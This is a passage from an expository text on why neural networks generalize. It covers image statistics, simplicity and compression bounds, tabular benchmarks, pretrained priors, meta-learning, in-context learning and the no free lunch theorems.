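Their main evidence goes back to the 1990s, when Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. They measured how strongly brightness varies at each spatial frequency k, where low frequencies are broad patches of light and dark and high frequencies are fine detail. The strength was

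power at frequency k ∝ 1 / k^1.81

Doubling the frequency therefore divides the power by about 3.5, whereas in random static all frequencies have equal power. The pattern is also the same at every scale. Averaging the pixels in blocks of up to 32 by 32 left the distribution of contrast unchanged. Turning every pixel black or white changed the exponent only from 1.81 to 1.80.

Ruderman explained this with a model in which cardboard shapes, each painted a single shade of grey, fall on the ground at random. Two nearby points probably lie on the same shape and have the same shade, while two distant points probably lie on different shapes and have unrelated shades. If the shapes come in a suitable range of sizes, the scaling law follows. So an image consists mostly of smooth regions, with sudden changes in shade at the edges of objects.

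Batterman and Woodward connect this to the optimizer. Gradient descent tends to find functions with a small norm, which are relatively smooth, and they conjecture that such functions suit images because images are smooth too. But smoothness in an image, where brightness changes little from one pixel to the next, doesn't imply smoothness in the classifier, where the label changes little between similar images. A task could depend entirely on fine detail.

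Kernel regression allows a more careful version of the argument. With the simplest kernel, the inner product of two images, the eigenvalues are the variances of the data along its main directions of variation. For photographs, these directions are mostly broad patterns of light and dark. The learner picks up those patterns first, which helps if the labels depend on them and hurts otherwise.

The scaling law also can't be the full explanation because it holds for some random noise. Noise generated with the same correlations between pairs of pixels as photographs follows the same law, but contains no objects such as frogs or trucks. Batterman and Woodward agree that correlations between pairs of pixels are not enough for classification, and argue that networks must find correlations among three or more. For handwritten digits, they plot how often three pixels in a given arrangement are all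 white, and these plots separate the digits better than plots for two pixels do. They judged this by eye and did not test how well a classifier could use the difference.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, whose work Batterman and Woodward also discuss, provide better evidence that networks use such correlations. They trained networks on artificial copies of CIFAR-10 that match the real images in their averages and pairwise correlations but only partly in higher-order ones. The results suggest that networks first use the average image of each class, then pairwise correlations, and later more complicated patterns. An older paper, *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017), also concluded that image networks rely on statistical cues, but it considered these cues sufficient for high accuracy only "in a narrow distributional sense", meaning on images with similar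 statistics.

Another proposal concerns how parts combine into wholes. Cagnetta and colleagues (2024), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, invented a task in which each class consists of a few high-level features, each of these consists of lower-level features, and so on. At every level, several combinations are synonyms, which can replace each other without changing the class. Suppose there are eight classes, three levels, two parts per feature and eight synonyms for each. Generating an input then takes seven choices among eight synonyms, so there are 8 × 8⁷, or about 17 million, different inputs. Deep convolutional networks need roughly

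number of classes × (number of synonyms)^(number of levels)

examples, which is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 here. With that many examples, the network can detect which low-level combinations go with the same classes, and it learns to treat them as equivalent.

This account describes the labels as well as the inputs, so unlike image statistics it can distinguish real labels from random ones. But the task is artificial, and how closely photographs or sentences follow such a hierarchy is a separate empirical question.

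### An explanation that starts from the network

Wilson puts more weight on the network's soft preference for simple functions, which here means functions with short descriptions. He supports this view with a bound that holds for each function h in a countable set:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every h at once. Wilson stresses that we can choose the prior P freely, as long as we do so before seeing the training data. P doesn't have to describe how targets arise, and the network doesn't have to use it. If P halves with every extra bit of a function's description, the bound becomes the one on compressed size that Goldblum and colleagues used.

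By this route, Lotfi and colleagues guaranteed in 2022, with 95% probability, that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. By the formula above, a bound that low from 50,000 images requires a description of the network shorter than about 4,000 bits, even if the network makes no training errors. Random labels for the same images take about 166,000 bits to record. A network that fits them can't have a much shorter description, so its error bound exceeds 100%. The bound therefore distinguishes real labels from random ones, which Zhang and colleagues had demanded of any good measure of generalization.

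Wilson adds that large networks, once trained, often compress to smaller files than small ones do, which could explain why adding parameters can improve generalization. He thinks the optimizer matters less. In his view, stochastic gradient descent can help, but an optimizer would have to be "actively adversarial" to find bad solutions. Peleg and Hein's experiments on small training sets fit this view poorly, since gradient descent did far better than random search.

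He also argues from the history of the field against a common reading of the no free lunch theorems, that each kind of problem needs its own specialized learner. Researchers once designed features by hand. They then built different networks for images, sequences and tables, and now they use transformers for nearly everything. A language model trained only to continue text can forecast numerical time series about as well as models built for that purpose.

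But this success can't come from the network alone. Wilson, citing Goldblum and colleagues, attributes it to a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity that networks and natural data share. The compression bound likewise depends on both the architecture and the data, since the same architecture gives a compressible network when trained on real labels and an incompressible one when trained on random labels.

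Batterman and Woodward argue that the data must explain why test accuracy differs between real and random labels, because the network and its preference for small norms are the same in both cases. They are answering the suggestion that, if gradient descent favours small norms, it can reach only a smaller *effective* class of functions, and that the size of this class may explain generalization. The same argument also works in reverse. The small Inception network did far better than the plain three-layer one on the same images and labels, and only the networks can explain that difference.

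### Data that do not suit the bias

If success depends on a match between the network and the data, the same networks should do worse on data without the right structure. The standard test is tabular data, where neighbouring columns, such as age and income, have no special relationship and a label can change abruptly at a threshold.

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared neural networks with methods that combine many decision trees, using 45 datasets, mostly with around 10,000 examples. The tree-based methods did better, and two further experiments suggest why. Smoothing the training targets markedly reduced the trees' accuracy but hardly changed the networks', so the trees had been using irregular patterns that the networks missed. When the data were rotated, which mixes the columns together,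 the networks did better than the trees. Decision trees split the data on one column at a time, which helps only when each column has a meaning of its own.

The gap has since narrowed, although Batterman and Woodward still wrote in 2025 that deep networks do "considerably less well" on tables. In *TabArena*, a benchmark published the same year, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues found that deep networks had caught up with tree methods when given more computing time and combined into ensembles. Networks trained in advance on many other tables did especially well on small datasets. The earlier results are therefore good evidence that the usual networks of the time had a bias unsuited to tables, but they do little to show that neural networks in general must have one.

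In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the bias directly. Their earlier work with random networks had traced the preference for simple functions largely to ReLU units, so they let an algorithm search for a better type of unit for each task. On image classification, it found units almost identical to the usual ones. On tabular data, some regression problems and some algorithmic tasks, it found units that favoured more complex functions and generalized better. This is more direct evidence than a comparison with trees, because the rest of the network stays the same. It also makes a general law seem a less likely explanation for the success on images. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* likewise calls the advantage of one architecture over another "a highly data-and task-dependent question".

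### Does calling a bias simple explain its success?

Sterkenburg and colleagues think explanations based on a preference for simple functions leave out a step, because they don't show why simple functions should be good.

Classical learning theory also favors simplicity, but in a whole class of functions. If the class has low *capacity*, meaning that it can't fit arbitrary labels, then training error and true error are probably close, whatever the distribution of the data. This holds even if the individual functions are complex. A class with a short description can also have unlimited capacity. The curves sin(αx) have just one adjustable number, α, yet for suitably placed points, any labels can be fitted by choosing the right α.

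The newer accounts apply the word "simple" to individual functions that have a small norm, are smooth or have a short program. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any of these properties to generalization in the same general way. They think that calling such functions simple, often with a reference to Occam's razor, hides a substantial assumption about the data.

Parity has a very short program, so it is simple by Kolmogorov's standard, but it has the lowest learnability of all the eigenfunctions in the example with the first kernel. We therefore can't tell whether a network will learn parity from the claim that networks prefer simple functions, unless we specify what we mean by "simple".

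Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to supply the missing step, without endorsing any of them.

One possible explanation is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen has proposed, as a basic principle of inductive reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. If so, data from the world may also have simple patterns. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this is a strong metaphysical claim. The success of machine learning might count as evidence for it, but then using the claim to explain that success would be circular.

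**People make the data simple.** Researchers decide what to record, how to divide it into classes and which examples to keep. These choices can make patterns easier to find even if nobody inserts a pattern deliberately. For example, the curators of CIFAR-10 removed ambiguous images, and Aitchison used this removal to explain the cold posterior effect. Human choices are a weaker explanation for text from the internet, which researchers arrange much less.

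**The bias suits particular domains.** On this view, there is no general principle, and researchers must find out which bias fits which kind of data, and why. Batterman and Woodward attempt this for images. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the view a retreat, because it lacks the generality of the classical theory and might not involve simplicity.

The evidence from tables and from modified units favours this last answer. Accepting it is a retreat only if a general principle was available, and the no free lunch theorems give little reason to expect one. The kernel case also shows that a local explanation can be precise, since it predicts the error from the eigenvalues and the target's shares without relying on a notion of simplicity.

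Wilson and others can reply that the missing theorem exists, since the compression bound applies to individual functions and holds for every distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues anticipate this reply and point out that the bound is tight only when functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is again an assumption about the learning problem.

That answer correctly explains what makes the bound small, but it understates the defenders' case. Once a network is trained, its file size and training error can be measured. If both are small enough, the guarantee follows without any assumption that the world is simple, provided that the sampling is independent and the prior was chosen in advance. The classical theory likewise promises a low true error only if the approximation error is low.

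The bound therefore gives a good reason to trust a particular trained network. It doesn't explain why a network that can be described in a few thousand bits can predict the labels of photographs of frogs and trucks, when almost all possible labelings of the same photographs cannot be predicted by any network that small.

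## Can a good prior be learned from earlier tasks?

The compression bound allows any prior fixed before we see the training data, so the prior can come from other data. Many networks now get part of their inductive bias this way. Developers train them on a large collection of text, images or artificial problems, and others then adapt them to tasks with far fewer examples. The bias a network gets from this earlier training is a *learned prior*. *Meta-learning*, or learning to learn, means training on many tasks so that new ones need fewer examples.

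### Tasks from a common source

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked out when this can succeed. In his model, an *environment* is a probability distribution over tasks, such as recognizing one person's face or one character of an alphabet. The learner starts with a family of classes of functions and has to pick the class that suits the environment best:

error of a class = average over tasks of the lowest true error that any function in the class achieves

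The learner doesn't know the environment, so it can't calculate this average. Instead it draws n tasks at random, receives m examples of each, and picks the class whose best functions make the fewest training errors.

The eight figures can illustrate how one task helps with another. Suppose Ann and Ben each label the figures by their own rule. Ann gives the first four labels in the earlier table of figures. As the discussion of Goodman showed, the only conjunction that fits these labels is "red" with the ordinary attributes and "odd" with the alternative ones. Ben says yes to the big red circle, the big red square and the big blue square, and no to the small red square. The rule "big" fits his labels, but no conjunction of the alternative attributes does. If Ann and Ben use the same vocabulary, it must be the ordinary one, so Ann's rule is "red". If we didn't assume that they shared a vocabulary,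 we could learn nothing about Ann's labels from Ben's.

Baxter proved that if n and m are large enough, with high probability the error of every class in the family is at most ε above its average training error. The exact formula is very conservative, and requires about 307,000 tasks for a family of 1,000 classes with ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence.

The way the requirement depends on the number of tasks is more useful. Suppose all tasks share a network with W weights, which turns each input into k features, and each task adds about k weights of its own to combine them. For n tasks, the learner has to determine W + nk numbers from nm examples. The number of examples per task therefore grows in proportion to

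k + W/n

The table uses k = 10 and W = 10,000, and leaves out constant factors.

| Tasks | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,010 | 10,010 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 110 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 110,000 |

Once the learner has good features, a new task needs only about k = 10 examples. But for the features to suit new tasks as well as the old ones, Baxter's theorem requires a number of tasks proportional to W, as in the last row. Baxter also describes an experiment in which he and Peter Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

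The guarantee covers only the average over tasks. If the lowest error achievable within the chosen class averages 2% across tasks, it can still be 20% or more on up to a tenth of them. The result also depends on the family of classes, which Baxter calls the learner's *hyper-bias*. If no class in the family suits the environment, more tasks won't help. He argues that a good family is often much easier to choose than a good class, because one only has to believe that some set of shared features exists.

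### Pretrained weights as a prior

People who adapt a pretrained network usually take its weights as the starting point for gradient descent and train on the new task from there. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, consider this a very limited way to pass on what the network has learned, since a starting point doesn't change which solutions the loss favours. They turned the earlier training into an explicit prior instead:

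1. Take a 50-layer ResNet that has already trained on ImageNet without its labels.
2. Train it a little longer and record how the weights move. Fit a normal distribution to them, including the most important correlations between weights.
3. Widen this distribution by a factor chosen on held-out examples of the new task.
4. Use the result as the prior for the new task.

The third step is necessary because confidence about the best weights for ImageNet doesn't justify confidence about the best weights for another dataset. Accuracy fell sharply when the prior wasn't widened enough.

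The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10 for different numbers of training images.

| Method | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average, plain normal prior | 86.1% | 68.0% | 44.9% | 11.6% | 4.4% |
| SGD from pretrained weights | 83.6% | 61.0% | 36.8% | 10.9% | 4.4% |
| SGD with the learned prior | 75.9% | 49.3% | 26.8% | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| Bayesian average, learned prior | 73.8% | 43.1% | 21.6% | 7.8% | 4.0% |

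The second and third rows both use gradient descent and the same pretrained network, so the difference between them is good evidence for the value of the prior itself. The difference is about 12 percentage points with 100 images and almost nothing with 50,000, when the new data largely determine the answer. The further gain from Bayesian averaging is harder to interpret, because the researchers also tuned the temperature, to values as low as 10⁻⁸.

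Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also checked whether the prior matched the new task. When they moved the network's weights in the directions in which the prior varies most, the test loss on CIFAR-10 rose much less than when they moved them in random directions. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both consist of photographs of things like animals and vehicles, so Baxter's assumption of a common source is plausible here.

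### Fine-tuning with a few hundred numbers

If earlier training has supplied most of the bias, a new task should require only a small change to the network. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how small. They trained only d numbers and let a fixed random projection spread them over all the weights:

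weights = pretrained weights + random projection of d numbers

They then looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. The tasks were to decide whether two sentences, or two questions, mean the same thing.

| Pretrained network | Sentences (3,700 examples) | Questions (363,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
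| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

These language models have hundreds of millions of weights. But the 90% standard is less demanding than it sounds. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%, which is about three quarters of that method's improvement over a coin flip.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured d on six language tasks every 10,000 steps. They found that d kept falling, although the pretraining never used those tasks. This is more direct evidence of a learned prior than the table provides, because the architecture stayed the same.

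The pretrained network can serve as a prior in the compression bound because it exists before anyone looks at the new examples. Only the d numbers then count towards the description. At 32 bits each, the 774 numbers for the questions take 24,768 bits, and the bound is about 15 percentage points above the training error. The 207 numbers for the sentences take only 6,624 bits, but there are so few examples that the bound is useless, at 79 points above the training error.

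In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained even fewer numbers, only 13 (26 bytes), in a language model with eight billion parameters. The model then solved 91% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) explains that the 13 numbers are weights on fixed random matrices. Since 26 bytes can't hold much mathematics, nearly all of the ability must have been in the pretrained model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, worked with these tiny changes, while training on example solutions needed changes 100 to 1,000 times as large for the same performance.

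### Practice on invented tasks

A *prior-fitted network* learns its prior from artificial tasks generated by a program someone has written. It is trained to predict a hidden label in each task from the task's other examples by minimizing log loss.

Suppose the generator labels the eight figures by a random conjunction half the time and completely at random the other half. Among generated tasks with the five labels from the earlier table, the small red circle is labeled yes in 77%. The network minimizes its average log loss by answering 77%, which is also the Bayesian posterior probability. It can therefore learn to give Bayesian answers without calculating a posterior.

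*TabPFN* applies this to tables. It was trained on tables generated from random causal models, in which some columns influence others. *TabClustPFN* (2026) puts the number of generated tables at about 130 million. After this training the weights stay fixed. The network reads a new table's labelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels in one pass. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2.8 seconds it outperformed an ensemble of the strongest other methods tuned for four hours.

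*TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that a single pass of a later version of TabPFN beats every other model on the TabArena benchmark. This is the developers' own claim, and two of TabArena's lead authors, Nick Erickson and Lennart Purucker, are listed as contributors in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), by Jäger, Erickson and colleagues. Independent tests don't always favour such networks. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, for example, found no advantage on medical records.

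The network's success depends on the generator. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), such a network works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those it was trained on. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that a mismatch can make predictions less accurate and their probabilities less reliable. How much a better generator helps is difficult to measure because, as *Shaping the Prior* (2026) points out, the second version of TabPFN changed both the generator and the architecture.

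This prior comes from people's ideas about what tables look like, so training transfers a designed prior into a network rather than discovering one. Pretraining on real tables is closer to Baxter's model. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites evidence that such pretraining can be competitive and that further training on real tables improved TabPFN's second version.

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) transferred a prior about language to a neural network. They drew many artificial languages from a Bayesian prior and adjusted the network's starting weights until it could learn each one from little data. The network could then learn formal patterns from few examples, as a Bayesian model does. It could also learn parts of English syntax from ordinary sentences, which are too complicated for most Bayesian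 models. The prior affects only the starting weights, so training on enough English can override it.

### Learning from a prompt

Large language models can also learn a task from a few examples in their prompt, without changing their weights. Xie and colleagues (2022) explained this *in-context learning* as Bayesian inference. Each document in the training text has some hidden theme or style, and a model has to infer it from the words so far to predict the next word well. In the same way, the model infers what the examples in a prompt have in common.

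Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) developed this into a theory of the errors. For squared error, the expected loss has two parts:

expected loss = average of (network's prediction − Bayesian prediction)² + expected loss of the Bayesian prediction

Better pretraining can reduce the first term. The second term is the uncertainty that even a perfect Bayesian would have, and only more examples in the prompt can reduce it.

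Raventós and colleagues (2023) studied which prior transformers use when they learn linear regression from prompts. Suppose the pretraining tasks have only two slopes, 1 and 3, and the prompt contains noisy examples from a line with slope 2.5. As the number of examples grows, a Bayesian whose prior contains only the two old slopes becomes more certain that the slope is 3. With a normal prior over all slopes, the estimate approaches 2.5.

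When there were few different pretraining tasks, the transformers behaved like the Bayesian who knows only the old tasks. Above a certain number of tasks, they behaved like the Bayesian with the normal prior and could solve new tasks. Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian because the pretraining set was still a finite list, and the exact Bayesian answer for that list was different. But it is non-Bayesian only relative to the list, since someone who regards the list as a sample from a wider range of tasks would also expect new slopes. The list alone doesn't determine that wider range, so the transformer and its training must have supplied the preference for filling the gaps smoothly.

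### Training on random programs

The broadest set of artificial tasks comes from random programs. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya et al., 2024) trained networks on the output of such programs, with a limit on their running time, to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik et al., 2026) let the program generator develop along with the network, and neither method needs real data.

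These networks also generalize to sequences that weren't in their training data. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that, because of the no free lunch theorems, the random programs can't fully explain this. The architecture and the optimizer must also contribute a bias, as does the choice of programming language.

### The theorem for sequences of tasks

Could experience with earlier tasks replace an initial bias altogether? Ebtekar and colleagues prove that it can't. Suppose a learner meets N tasks one after another and, generously, finds out the complete target function of each. With n inputs and k labels, there are k^n possible targets per task. After m tasks:

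1. There are k^((N−m)n) ways for the remaining tasks to turn out.
2. Exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them give the next task any particular target.
3. Every target for the next task therefore occurs in equally many of the possible continuations.

The proof assigns a number to each possible target, so a sequence of tasks becomes a single function from positions in the sequence to numbers. The ordinary counting argument then applies to that function.

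Suppose the targets of the first 100 tasks on the eight figures were all conjunctions. If every sequence of tasks is equally likely, the chance that the next target is a conjunction is still 28/256, or about 11%.

This is compatible with Baxter's theorem. If all sequences were equally likely, 100 conjunctions in a row would have a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁶. The learner would almost always see tasks without any pattern, and no restricted class would have a low training error. Someone who has seen 100 conjunctions can conclude that the source favours conjunctions if they considered such a source possible beforehand. Baxter allows for such a source by assuming that all tasks are independent draws from one environment. Someone who is certain that all sequences are equally likely would have to attribute the 100 conjunctions to chance.

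Adding more levels doesn't remove the need for an assumption. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes this point about statistical modelling in general, where any procedure for choosing assumptions is itself a choice. But the assumption at a higher level can be much weaker. For example, it is easier to defend the assumption that the tasks share some features than to defend a particular list of features.

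### Schurz's defence of meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz accepts that nobody can prove induction reliable, but argues that *meta-induction* is still justified. Meta-induction means applying induction to methods of prediction, by recording how well each available method has done and giving more weight to the successful ones.

Schurz's own theorems cover other measures of success, but the case of log loss is the simplest. Give each of N methods a starting weight of 1/N and average their predictions, updating the weights by Bayes' rule. By the same argument as for the universal prior,

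total loss of the average ≤ total loss of the best method + log₂ N

With eight methods, the average loses at most 3 bits more than the best of them over any sequence, even one an adversary chooses. If the best method loses 469 bits over 1,000 digits, the average loses at most 472. Like the universal prior's guarantee, this one is useless if the digits are coin flips, so it doesn't conflict with the no free lunch theorems.

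Wolpert replied to Schurz in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2023). He agreed that meta-induction offers a free lunch, but a limited one. The theorems compare two learners' average errors, whereas Schurz's result concerns how their errors are related on the same sequence. The copier in the earlier table had this kind of advantage because it never trailed "always yes" by much.

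Schurz then argues from experience that a meta-inductivist should rely on inductive methods now, because they have the best record so far. The result for sequences of tasks implies that this record alone isn't evidence about the future. Schurz can answer that relying on the record risks little, because the weights will shift to another method if induction begins to fail.

That answer depends on regular feedback, such as a forecaster gets by learning each day whether it rained. A network that labels a million photographs before anyone checks them gets no feedback in time to change methods. As with cross-validation, the available methods also limit how good the result can be. Schurz therefore gives a good reason to follow the most successful available method, but not a reason to expect it to do well.

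### Where did the first bias come from?

People's learning abilities are partly a product of evolution, which raises the question of what evolution started from. Ebtekar and colleagues use a simple model in which each creature in an infinite population computes a function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day the creatures are given one number, and those that don't return it unchanged die. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11.

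If the original creatures were a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day, and only 1 in 19 (5%) survives that day. Natural selection works here exactly like Bayes' rule, with the original population as the prior.

A slight initial bias changes this. Suppose one creature in a thousand follows the rule "return x" and the rest are a uniform sample. Only about one in 6,859 of the rest survives the first three days, so afterwards "return x" makes up about 87% of the population. If the next number is 0, about 88% survive. If the one in a thousand had instead followed the longer rule, which also fits 4, 8 and 11 but turns 0 into 9, fewer than 1% would survive. So the initial bias can be tiny, but it has to favor a rule that also gives the right answer for new numbers.

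Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the initial bias toward simple functions came from chemistry. Molecules that combine at random can form simple computing devices more easily than complicated ones, so functions with small circuits would have been common from the beginning. Each later generation then inherited what selection had preserved. This plausibly explains why simple functions were available to early life, but not why survival depended on them, which also required an environment that simple rules could predict.
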